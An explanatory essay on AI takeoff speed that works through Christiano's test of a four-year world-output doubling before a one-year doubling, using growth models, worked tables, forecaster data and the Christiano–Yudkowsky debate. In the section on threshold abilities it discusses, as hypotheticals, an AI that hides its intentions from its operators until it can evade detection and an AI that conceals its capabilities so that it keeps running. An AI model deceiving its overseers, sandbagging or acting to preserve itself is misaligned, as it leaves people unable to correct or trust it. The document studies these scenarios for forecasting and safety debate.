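# Fast and slow AI takeoff in growth models: the test of a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

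## Takeoff speed and the arithmetic of growth

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is AI's transition from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Takeoff speed is how quickly that happens, and proposed lengths for the transition range from minutes to centuries. A faster takeoff would leave people less time to respond. A legislature could pass several laws in ten years but probably none in ten days.

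AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* observes that criteria for when a takeoff has occurred are usually vague. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more precise criterion, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles over a single year. World output is the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Applying the test takes some arithmetic of growth, and much of the later research on takeoff borrows its equations from growth economists.

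### The intelligence explosion and Bostrom's classes

The idea behind takeoff predates the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

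Good's conclusion depends on an unstated premise that machines get better at design fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of improving them. Each new machine is a better designer, but it faces a harder problem because its predecessors have already made the easier improvements. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's word "unquestionably" because the explosion may not happen if ideas get harder to find or if the process runs short of an essential input, such as computing power or data. Good also doesn't say how long the explosion would take.

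The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied durations in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom measured takeoff from the first machine with human-level general intelligence to one that is radically superintelligent, and sorted the possibilities into three classes:

- slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries
- moderate takeoff, lasting months or years
- fast takeoff, lasting minutes to days

A takeoff of a few weeks falls between Bostrom's fast and moderate categories. The terms have also changed meaning since Bostrom defined them. A takeoff that counts as slow under Christiano's test could easily last only a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

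Bostrom expected a fast or moderate takeoff. He argued that the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). He expected effort to rise once human-level AI attracted money and attention, and to rise much faster after the "crossover", the point beyond which most of the effort comes from the system itself. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, accepts the ratio as true by definition but doubts the rest of the argument. It objects mainly to the step from human-level AI to the crossover, because a project that attracts more interest is still a long way from contributing more to its own improvement than the rest of the world does. The ratio alone doesn't determine takeoff speed, which depends on how effort and difficulty change as the system improves.

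### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Bostrom's classes concern what machines can do, while Christiano's test concerns economic growth. Tom Davidson, who built one of the first detailed models of takeoff, separated the two in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). Capability takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities improve as they approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI moves from a significant effect on the world to a transformative one. Davidson counted AI's economic impact as significant if it added about $5 trillion a year to world output, and as transformative if it caused a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, such as a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth.

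A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can happen without the other. Capability takeoff would be fast and impact takeoff slow if AI passed human ability within a year but regulation and safety concerns kept it out of most workplaces, with these barriers coming down over several decades. The reverse can happen if businesses adopt more advanced systems with less delay than earlier ones, so that the effects of many years of progress arrive close together. In Davidson's extreme case, rules block nearly all economic use of AI until a system with goals of its own seizes power by force. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capability takeoff, and harder to forecast because more things influence it.

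### Growth rates and doubling times

The International Monetary Fund forecasts that the world economy will grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Doubling times show more clearly than a single percentage like this how much a change in growth matters. A quantity that grows by a constant fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

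| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | 134 |
| 9% | 8 years | 237 |
| 19% | 4 years | 569 |
| 41% | 2 years | 3,106 |
| 100% | 1 year | 102,400 |

The first row is roughly the world's present growth rate. The third and last rows give the two rates in Christiano's test, though output can double over four years without growing by exactly 19% each year. The common shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage to get the doubling time works well at the top of the table and badly at the bottom, where it gives 0.7 years instead of one.

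### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Each row of that table describes exponential growth, in which the doubling time never changes. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the size of the quantity, so each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed ratio. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells an example that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI programs running on those computers take over designing them. The first doubling still takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on.

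| Speed, starting from 1 | Years elapsed, exponential | Years elapsed, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 |

After two years the two columns are identical. After four years the exponential computer is four times as fast as at the start, while the hyperbolic one has doubled infinitely many times, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4. Mathematicians call the point where this happens a singularity. The same thing happens whenever each doubling takes a fixed fraction q of the time the previous one took, with q below 1. If the first doubling takes time D, the whole infinite series takes D / (1 − q).

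Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject expects a real quantity to become infinite. Exponential growth describes the early stages of many processes well, and it too stops when something runs out. A hyperbola can likewise fit for a while and then fail, but it is worth taking seriously because it may fit over an enormous range of sizes first. In Solomonoff's example, a limit at a thousand times the starting speed would leave the first 3.99 years of the curve almost unchanged.

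### The equation most of the models share

Whether AI progress would speed up in this way depends on the balance that Good's argument skipped, between better researchers and harder problems. Most models of takeoff express that balance with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · E^λ · A^(1−β)

- **A** is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. In models of AI, A usually stands for the efficiency of the software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power.
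- **E** is research effort, for instance the number of researchers.
- **λ** (lambda) captures the loss from duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5 they make only 1.4 times as much, because they repeat one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
- **β** (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find, or "fishing out". If β is zero, a constant effort keeps technology growing at a constant percentage. The higher β is, the more effort the next 1% costs.
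- **δ** (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.

Dividing both sides by A turns the equation into a growth rate, which is how *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents it:

growth rate of A = δ · E^λ / A^β

This has the shape of Bostrom's ratio, with effort on top and difficulty underneath, except that both now follow a definite rule.

If the research staff never grows, E stays constant while A^β keeps rising. Technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls, and each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. Steady growth therefore requires a steadily growing E. Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model because research produces the growth, but something outside the research process, such as a rising population, has to keep supplying researchers. This matches the history of industries from agriculture to semiconductors,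 where Cunningham and colleagues note that stable progress has taken ever more research effort.

If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. With a fixed stock of hardware, doubling software efficiency, A, doubles the number of AI researchers. The larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of the remaining ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β.

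In symbols, research effort becomes E = kA, where k is a constant that reflects the hardware. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

An exponent of 1 on the right-hand side would mean exponential growth. When λ exceeds β, the exponent exceeds 1 and growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes one year. With a constant human staff, the next three doublings take about 1.4, 2 and 2.8 years. With AI researchers and a λ of 0.75, they take about 0.84, 0.71 and 0.59 years, and the infinite series of doublings would finish in a little more than six years. With AI researchers and a λ of 0.25, they take about 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7 years. In this last case, full automation makes the slowdown gentler but does not prevent it, so a machine that designs its own successors is not enough for an explosion.

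The ratio **r = λ/β**, known as the returns to research effort, reduces the condition to a single number. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a constant rate if r equals 1 and fades if r is below 1. The ratio also has a meaning without any automation. When research effort grows at a steady rate, technology settles into growing r times as fast, so that each doubling of cumulative effort brings r doublings of A. Economists can therefore estimate r from the records of human research, before AI has taken over any of it. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β instead. Both quantities cross 1 at the same point, but their values are generally different.)

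The argument depends heavily on the step from E to kA. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) find this step straightforward when better software only makes AI researchers cheaper to run. When software also makes each system more capable, they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which they call "potentially questionable". Their version of the model also leaves out shortages of computing power and data. And r cannot stay above 1 forever, because software will eventually reach physical and computational limits.

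### Dates from trends, durations from models

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. That length has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues calculate that if this trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete tasks that take an expert several months. The calculation doesn't use a theory of why the trend exists, so it can't show when the trend will end.

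Hyperbolic trends are especially risky to extrapolate. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past world population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. On such a curve the doubling time is always about half the time left. Population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that, on the curve, it should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Population in fact left the curve in the 1990s. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Von Foerster did not take the date literally. Rocha (2026),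 in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, points out that the paper's closing discussion expects social, biological or ecological limits to intervene. The formula fitted some two thousand years of data but did not include those limits.

A growth model starts from a mechanism and estimates how much progress would speed up, and how quickly, if research became fully automated and the parameters took given values. It doesn't predict when the automation will happen. Chan and colleagues give an example that uses averages of existing estimates for AI research (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01) and a first doubling of software efficiency that takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, after which a year of progress at today's speed would take about five weeks.

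The result depends on more than r. A λ of 1.40 looks strange, since it implies that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, whereas researchers stepping on each other's toes would make progress less than double. Halving both λ and β keeps r at about 1.4, but each doubling then takes 87% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 32 months instead of 17.

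## The test: a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano's blog post *Takeoff speeds* (24 February 2018) counted a takeoff as slow if "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" comes before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected the same pattern at other speeds, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on. His *Arguments about fast takeoff* gave a shorter version for an online forum, in which the economy doubles over "some 4 year interval" before it doubles over "any 1 year interval".

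The intervals can start on any day of the year. A four-year doubling needs average growth roughly six times the present rate. In a slow takeoff, the world economy therefore goes through a period of faster growth than any living person has seen, before growth speeds up further.

### When the four years have to end

The word "before" is ambiguous when the four-year and one-year intervals overlap. Suppose growth jumps overnight from 3% a year to 100%. Output doubles in the following year. It also more than doubles over the four years made up of that year and the three years before it, because 1.03³ × 2 is about 2.19. This four-year interval starts before the one-year interval, and if it is moved back by a month, it also ends earlier and output still more than doubles within it. If overlapping intervals counted, even an instantaneous jump would pass as a slow takeoff, and only an economy that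 had stopped growing beforehand could fail the test.

AI Impacts avoids this problem by requiring the four-year doubling to end before the one-year doubling begins. The test is then whether output has completed a four-year doubling by the first moment from which it doubles within a year. If growth has been speeding up all along, only the four years before that moment need checking, because growth was fastest then.

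Once output has doubled over four years with no one-year doubling under way, the takeoff counts as slow, whatever happens next. A fast takeoff can be confirmed only after output has doubled within a year, so the test gives little warning to the people who would most need it.

### Four paths through the test

The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates a takeoff with successive doublings of 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, where 24 years is close to the current pace. The one-year doubling begins in year 34. If growth is steady within each doubling, output grows by 19% in the last two years of the eight-year doubling and then doubles over the next two years, so it grows 2.38-fold in the four years before the one-year doubling. This path passes the test because its first four-year doubling is complete eight months before the one-year doubling begins.

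Doublings of 24, 5 and 1 years look almost as gradual, but they fail the test. The four years before the one-year doubling are all part of the five-year doubling, so output grows by a factor of 2^(4/5), or about 1.74, in that time, which is less than the required doubling. A jump from 3% growth to 100% fails by much more, since four years at 3% add only 13%.

A growth path can pass the main test but fail the companion test. For example, an economy that has been growing at 3% a year might grow by 5%, 10%, 25% and 45% in successive years, and then by 100%. Output roughly doubles in the four years before the 100% year, so the path passes the main test. It fails the companion test because the first two-year doubling begins early in the 25% year, and output has grown only 1.44-fold in the eight years before that point.

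| Path | Growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Four before one | Growth in the eight years before the first two-year doubling | Eight before two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of 24, 8, 2 and 1 years | 2.38-fold | pass | 2.00-fold | pass, exactly |
| Doublings of 24, 5 and 1 years | 1.74-fold | fail | 1.90-fold | fail |
| 3% growth, then 100% | 1.13-fold | fail | 1.27-fold | fail |
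| 3% growth, then 5%, 10%, 25%, 45%, 100% | 2.09-fold | pass | 1.44-fold | fail |

In the last path, only four years separate ordinary growth from an economy that doubles every year. A government that spent two of those years deciding whether the 5% and 10% figures were a temporary boom would have two left.

The test is also hard to pass if explosive growth comes soon. If output grew only 3% a year in 2025 and 2026, a one-year doubling that began in January 2029 would count as part of a slow takeoff only if growth averaged about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028. If the doubling began in January 2030, growth would have to average 25% a year from 2027 to 2029. Someone who expects output to start doubling yearly within two or three years should therefore expect a fast takeoff, unless they also expect the economy to change drastically next year.

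### The general case

These paths change speed in steps. On a smooth hyperbolic path, a single number settles the test. Let Y be world output, and suppose its growth rate is proportional to Y^B for some positive constant B:

dY/dt = c · Y^(1+B)

Here c is a constant that sets the overall pace. A larger B means that growth responds more strongly to the size of the economy. (B is a different quantity from the β in Jones's equation. The fully automated software model has the same form as this one, with λ − β in the place of B, but it describes the efficiency of software and not world output.)

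The time that output takes to double from a level Y comes from integrating dY / (c · Y^(1+B)) between Y and 2Y:

doubling time = (1 − 2^(−B)) / (c · B · Y^B)

Output Y appears only in the denominator, as Y^B. Each time output doubles, the denominator grows by a factor of **ρ = 2^B**, so the next doubling takes 1/ρ as long. With B equal to 1, ρ is 2 and each doubling takes half as long as the last.

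The first one-year doubling starts when the doubling time has fallen to one year. The doubling just before it took ρ times as long, or ρ years. That is at most four years if ρ is at most 4, so **the path passes if B is at most 2**. The companion test gives the same condition, because the doubling before the first two-year doubling takes 2ρ years, which is at most 8 when ρ is at most 4. The two tests can disagree only on uneven paths such as the four-year ramp.

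| B | ρ | Doubling times, ending with the first one-year doubling | Growth in the four years before it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8, 2, 1.4, 1 years | 4.7-fold | slow |
| 1 | 2 | 8, 4, 2, 1 years | 3-fold | slow |
| 2 | 4 | 64, 16, 4, 1 years | 2-fold | slow, exactly at the limit |
| 3 | 8 | 512, 64, 8, 1 years | 1.65-fold | fast |

Christiano's own guess was near the second row. In *Hyperbolic growth*, a post from 2017, he sketched a future in which output doubles over the 20 years to 2025, then over 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, with a six-month doubling ending in June 2043. On those dates the one-year doubling begins in 2042, after four years in which output has grown about 2.6-fold, so the path passes the test comfortably. He meant the sketch to show the doubling times rather than the dates, since he had little idea whether the acceleration would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.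 He based the doubling times on how doublings had shortened over the past two thousand years. He conceded that such extrapolation is speculative, but thought it less so than assuming that the slowdown of the last forty years would continue forever.

### Davidson's ratios

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* turns the test into a scale by dividing each doubling time by the next one. It treats ratios of 4 or more as fast takeoff and ratios of 2 or less as slow, and gives ratios in between neither label. The upper threshold matches the four-to-one proportion in Christiano's test, and the lower one matches Christiano's guess of about 2. Davidson's best guess in 2023 was that a couple of the ratios would be 3 or 4 during the transition and that later ones would settle slightly below 2. He put the probability of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%, but also found it plausible that every ratio would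 stay below 2.

The ratios give more information than a pass or a fail, but they don't always agree with the test. Doublings of 24, 8, 2 and 1 years have ratios of 3, 4 and 2. The 4 is fast on Davidson's scale, although the path passes both of Christiano's tests. The ratios also depend on where the counting starts. Suppose output has been doubling every five years and abruptly starts to double every year. If the change comes at the end of a doubling, the doubling times are 5 and 1 years, and the ratio is 5. If the change comes halfway through a doubling, that doubling takes 2.5 years at the old speed and half a year at the new one. The doubling times are then 5, 3 and 1 years, with ratios of about 1.7 and 3, and the jump no longer looks fast. Under Christiano's wording, the path fails in both cases because the test covers every possible interval, not just one chain of doublings.

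Davidson considered ratios less arbitrary than a measure in years, but harder to think about. As an alternative he used the time that growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. He chose 5% because it is well above the recent rate, and 20% because people would probably struggle to keep up with change at that speed. The two measures are linked on a smooth hyperbolic path. If g is the growth rate at a given moment, the equation for Y implies dg/dt = B · g², so 1/g falls by B every year. Growth of 5% a year corresponds to a 1/g of about 20.5, and growth of 20% to about 5.5. The rise therefore takes **15/B years**:

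- 15 years if B is 1
- 7.5 years if B is 2, at the limit of the test
- 5 years if B is 3, which fails

A takeoff can be fast in Christiano's sense and still give people years of visible acceleration. His definition covers everything from that case to an AI that transforms the world in an afternoon, so the probability of a fast takeoff shouldn't be read as the probability of a takeoff in weeks.

### What "slow" does and does not mean

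Christiano's "slow takeoff" is far more abrupt than the everyday sense of the phrase, which suggests decades in which institutions adapt. He expected AI to produce explosive growth, and he expected the gap between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI to last years rather than months or decades. He disagreed with believers in fast takeoff about the period before that explosion. As he described their view, growth would rise from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at around 30%. He expected such a period, and he expected the most powerful systems to appear in a world that weaker ones had already changed beyond recognition.

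For this reason Christiano wrote that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact, sooner. In a debate about the post (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and prominent defender of fast takeoff, called this phrasing "disingenuous". The disagreement depends on what the two sides hold fixed. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way, a slow takeoff brings large effects in the 2030s that a fast one would not, and Christiano is right. Yudkowsky replied that the date isn't fixed, because beliefs about how intelligence grows affect both the expected date and the expected speed of takeoff. People who expect slow takeoff usually put the large effects later than he did. Davidson's comparison instead holds fixed how much computation it takes to train an AI that can do almost any cognitive task. On that assumption a slower takeoff brings such an AI sooner, because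 the earlier systems do more to speed up AI development.

Yudkowsky thought growth would probably stay at around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. No statistical office would then record the first one-year doubling, but he was willing to count an AI's consumption of the solar system over a few days as growth in output. On that basis, he thought it overwhelmingly likely that no four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling.

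The labels also presuppose that output will at some point double within a year. If growth stays near 3% for the rest of the century, output never doubles within four years, so the criterion for slow takeoff is not met, but it would be absurd to call the result a fast takeoff. If growth instead rises to 25% and stays there, output doubles within four years but never within one, which meets the short form of the criterion even though explosive growth never happens.

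The test is also separate from the contrast that opens Christiano's post, where fast takeoff meant a breakthrough within a small group and slow takeoff meant a continuous acceleration spread across the broader economy or a large firm. That contrast concerns who builds advanced AI and how, while the test concerns only the path of output. A ten-person company might discover how to automate most office work, and its customers might then take six years to reorganise around the discovery. Output could easily double over four of those years, so a small group would have started a slow takeoff. Thousands of firms might also use AI for a decade with modest results until cheap robots removed the last obstacle, and growth could then jump from 4% to 100%. That takeoff would be fast and widely distributed. A slow takeoff also wouldn't guarantee that power stays dispersed, since Christiano's description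 of it includes a single large firm.

### What forecasters expect

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, opened a question on the test about a month after Christiano published it. In April 2025, the combined forecast on Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) was 57%, with a range of 40% to 65%, from 221 forecasters. It was still 57% in October 2025. The forecast for the companion test, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), was slightly higher, at 61% from 45 forecasters in September 2025.

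A third question is whether growth will become this fast at all. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked Metaculus users for the chance of any four-year doubling before 2050. Their forecast rose from 34.4% in December 2024, with 91 forecasters, to 43% by October 2025, with 92. Since only one forecaster was added, the rise probably reflects existing forecasters changing their minds, and a few of them could have moved the combined forecast.

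The 57% for Christiano's test and the 43% for a four-year doubling are inconsistent if both are plain probabilities for the period up to 2050. A four-year doubling can't come before a one-year doubling unless a four-year doubling happens, so the first probability should be no higher than the second. One explanation is that the two groups of forecasters disagree. Another is that people answering the first question assumed there would be a takeoff and gave the chance that it would be slow. The two figures would then imply roughly a 25% chance of a slow takeoff by 2050, an 18% chance of a fast one and a 57% chance of neither. On this reading, the 57% for Christiano's test means that forecasters thought slow takeoff somewhat more likely than fast, and it is much weaker evidence that either is coming than it would be as a plain probability.

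A bet on a related question provides more recent evidence. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others agreed to stake $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The stakes are fair if his side has a 20% chance of winning.

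The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Christiano's test has no such rule, and a world that lost half its output in a war and rebuilt it within four years would technically satisfy it. But the bet requires much less growth. Four years in a row of 15% growth would raise output by only 75%, so MacAskill's side could win years before the world economy had doubled over any four-year interval.

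## Does gradual progress in AI mean gradual growth? Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano's case for slow takeoff starts from two premises. The first is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The second is that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as with the more intelligent one. If both are true, the economy should go through a period of very fast growth before it starts to double every year.

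In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's post section by section, and the two then debated it in an online chat. The transcript shows little disagreement about the first premise. Yudkowsky expected that people would always be able to point to some precursor in hindsight, but he rejected the second premise as "a massively invalid reasoning step".

### How much earlier, and how much worse

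The first premise doesn't specify how much earlier the slightly worse AI arrives. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, at the University of Chicago. A reactor that could almost sustain one existed about an hour earlier. Christiano's test requires the slightly worse AI to arrive early enough to help double world output over four years.

Christiano had a financial argument for a longer gap. Suppose a developer can raise some sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that merely transforms the world, and would have earned six months of enormous profits. This is a good reason to expect a precursor, but six months is much less than four years. Going back four years takes eight halvings, which leaves 1/256 of the money. An AI trained on half the money could plausibly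 be almost as useful, but this is much less clear for one trained on 1/256 of it.

Progress can also be perfectly smooth and still too fast to pass the test. Suppose the economy without AI grows by 3% a year, and AI adds output that grows by a factor of m each year. World output doubles over the next year once AI produces 0.97/(m − 2) times as much as the rest of the economy.

| Yearly factor for AI output (m) | AI's share of world output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in world output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
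|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 66% | 3.13-fold | slow |
| 3 | 49% | 2.19-fold | slow |
| 4 | 33% | 1.67-fold | fast |
| 10 | 11% | 1.26-fold | fast |

Takeoff in this imaginary economy is fast if AI's output grows by a factor of more than about 3.2 every year, even though nothing ever jumps. Gradual progress in AI therefore implies gradual growth only if the progress is also slow enough. Christiano expected that when AI's contribution in a field matched that of humans, AI would take about a year to become twice as impactful, which is well below that threshold.

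### Usefulness and the chimpanzee comparison

Christiano holds the second premise because developers optimise AI for usefulness. If a simple change would make a system ten times as useful, someone has a strong incentive to find it early. By the time AI is powerful, developers should have made most of the easy improvements, and the remaining ones should each add only a little.

Chimpanzees are a problem for this argument. Their brains have most of the machinery of human brains, but chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. If the last AI before human level resembled a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless and takeoff would probably be fast.

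Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for leaving more offspring, not for usefulness, and a talent for science or technology did little to help a chimpanzee do that. Shared knowledge is a huge advantage to a group over many generations, but natural selection doesn't act on benefits that lie far in the future. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at building up knowledge could therefore go unused for a very long time. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally hires salespeople, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. Such a leap is possible only because the chief executive had been strangely indifferent to profit, whereas AI companies care about it.

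Yudkowsky agreed that aiming for general ability should change the curve somewhat, but he thought the chimpanzee case still showed what kinds of minds are possible. Fairly few genetic changes turned an ape into a species that could build nuclear power plants, although evolution had selected its ancestors for tasks like chipping hand axes and outwitting each other. He concluded that some small changes in design must open up many fields at once. Christiano's answer explains why evolution could have missed such a change for so long, but it doesn't rule out AI developers missing one too.

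The AI researcher Richard Ngo divided Christiano's answer into two claims. The first is that animals could easily have evolved culture if evolution had selected for it, and Ngo was about 50% confident of this. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. Ngo was about 30% confident of this, because researchers may miss an easy improvement for years while looking in the wrong direction.

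Ngo doubts the first claim partly because a small gain in learning ability can greatly speed up the growth of culture. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill survives for an average of 1/(1 − p) rounds of copying, so raising p from 90% to 95% doubles the average from 10 rounds to 20. One reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. A species that slowly became better at copying would then acquire skills one after another, and its total stock of skills might still grow smoothly.

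The chimpanzee comparison does not help predict the timing of AI progress. Alexander notes that humans and chimpanzees separated about 7 million years ago, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. Scaled to the history of AI since 1955, that gap becomes about one year between chimpanzee-level and human-level AI, which would be a fast takeoff. Counting from the origin of life, about 3.8 billion years ago, shortens it to six weeks. There is no good reason to prefer either starting point, or to expect AI research to progress in proportion to evolution. The chimpanzee case is evidence that large jumps in ability are possible, but only weak evidence that AI will make one.

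### Most of the technology, little of the impact

Yudkowsky argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology often has much less than 10% of the impact. He pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, combined mostly familiar techniques with a few new ones but broke the trend in how well computers played.

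Christiano thought AlphaGo was a smaller jump than Yudkowsky believed. He explained the jump by saying that people had invested extremely little in Go, and he repeated this in a follow-up discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky. A large laboratory can leap ahead of a field in which the best programs came from individual programmers, but it can't easily do the same in an industry that has spent trillions of dollars on research, because its competitors have already found the easier improvements. Christiano expected AI to be such an industry by the time it became dangerous.

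This reply depends on how broadly one defines the field. Yudkowsky observed that the world was spending heavily on transport when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, but very little of that money went to machines like theirs. Similarly, companies could spend a trillion dollars on AI while a small project tried an approach the others had neglected. Christiano's argument works if spending on AI in general also pays for the particular methods that lead to the most powerful systems. He thought it would, since most uses of machine learning draw on the same techniques.

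Christiano and Yudkowsky could each pick technologies that suited their case, so their examples can't settle how common jumps are. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* looks at the base rate. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that lifts some measure of progress substantially above its past trend, and finds such jumps extremely rare across technologies in general. AI Impacts found no convincing argument that AI is more prone to them, but treats the question as open.

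### Abilities that matter only past a threshold

Some abilities are of little use until they are almost perfect. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wants to act against its operators and can hide 95% of what its actions mean. It does nothing because it expects them to catch it. A slightly better AI that can hide everything has no reason to wait, so a small improvement in skill changes its behaviour completely.

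Alexander adds that an AI might hide how capable it is, which would keep growth below what its abilities allow until it stopped hiding them. This would make a fast takeoff more likely, but only if the AI hid commercially valuable skills as well as dangerous ones. An AI that wanted its developer to keep running it would have good reason to be useful at ordinary work, which would raise output.

Yudkowsky's other example of a threshold was the nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, but keeps growing until something stops it if the average is 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk to less than 1/20,000 of its starting size and the second has grown about 22,000-fold.

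The example shows that a tiny change can separate fading from explosive growth, but the speed of that growth in calendar time also depends on how long each generation lasts. At a factor of 1.001, the reaction needs 693 generations to double. That is quick in a reactor because a neutron generation lasts a small fraction of a second. If a generation of AI systems took a month to build its successor, 693 generations would take 58 years. An AI that had only just crossed such a threshold would therefore improve slowly, unless each round of improvement was very short or later improvements moved it far past the threshold.

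### Self-improvement

Yudkowsky thought that self-improvement made AI different from every earlier technology. An AI could read its own source code, copy itself and run experiments on the copies, none of which people have ever been able to do. He therefore saw little reason to expect the smooth curves of ordinary industries to continue.

Christiano also expected self-improvement to cause runaway growth, but he thought an AI that was mediocre at improving AI would come before one that was great at it. At some point humans and AI together would make progress twice as fast as humans alone. The next doubling in speed might take six months, and the one after that three months. He argued that if a system could reach overwhelming power in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have got there first.

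Some arithmetic shows what he meant. Suppose human researchers contribute one unit of progress a year, and AI's contribution doubles annually.

| Year | Human contribution | AI contribution | Total | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 67% |

AI overtakes the humans after year 3, and the total then grows noticeably faster, but never faster than AI's own contribution was already growing. For progress to go from doubling every year to doubling every ten seconds when AI overtakes the humans, AI would have to contribute almost nothing until then.

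Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress well enough to draw such a table. He asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been "exactly as fast" as evolution. He also thought the step from mediocre to great self-improvement might take a month or an hour.

Alexander sided with Christiano. Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in 2021, had probably made AI research slightly easier, but superintelligence did not follow within days. Alexander also compared AI to laboratory interns, who can do much of the work even if they need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems. Yudkowsky's view requires a wide gap between systems that help a little and systems that can do everything, and Alexander saw no particular evidence of such a gap. But the table assumes that the contributions of humans and AI add together. If AI can't do some essential part of the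 research, the speed at which humans do that part limits overall progress until AI learns to do it. Progress could then accelerate abruptly.

### Whether the precursor has to be deployed

The second premise is about what a slightly worse AI would do to the world if people used it, but Christiano's test counts only what the economy produces. A precursor adds almost nothing to world output while it is kept in a laboratory or held up for five years by licensing.

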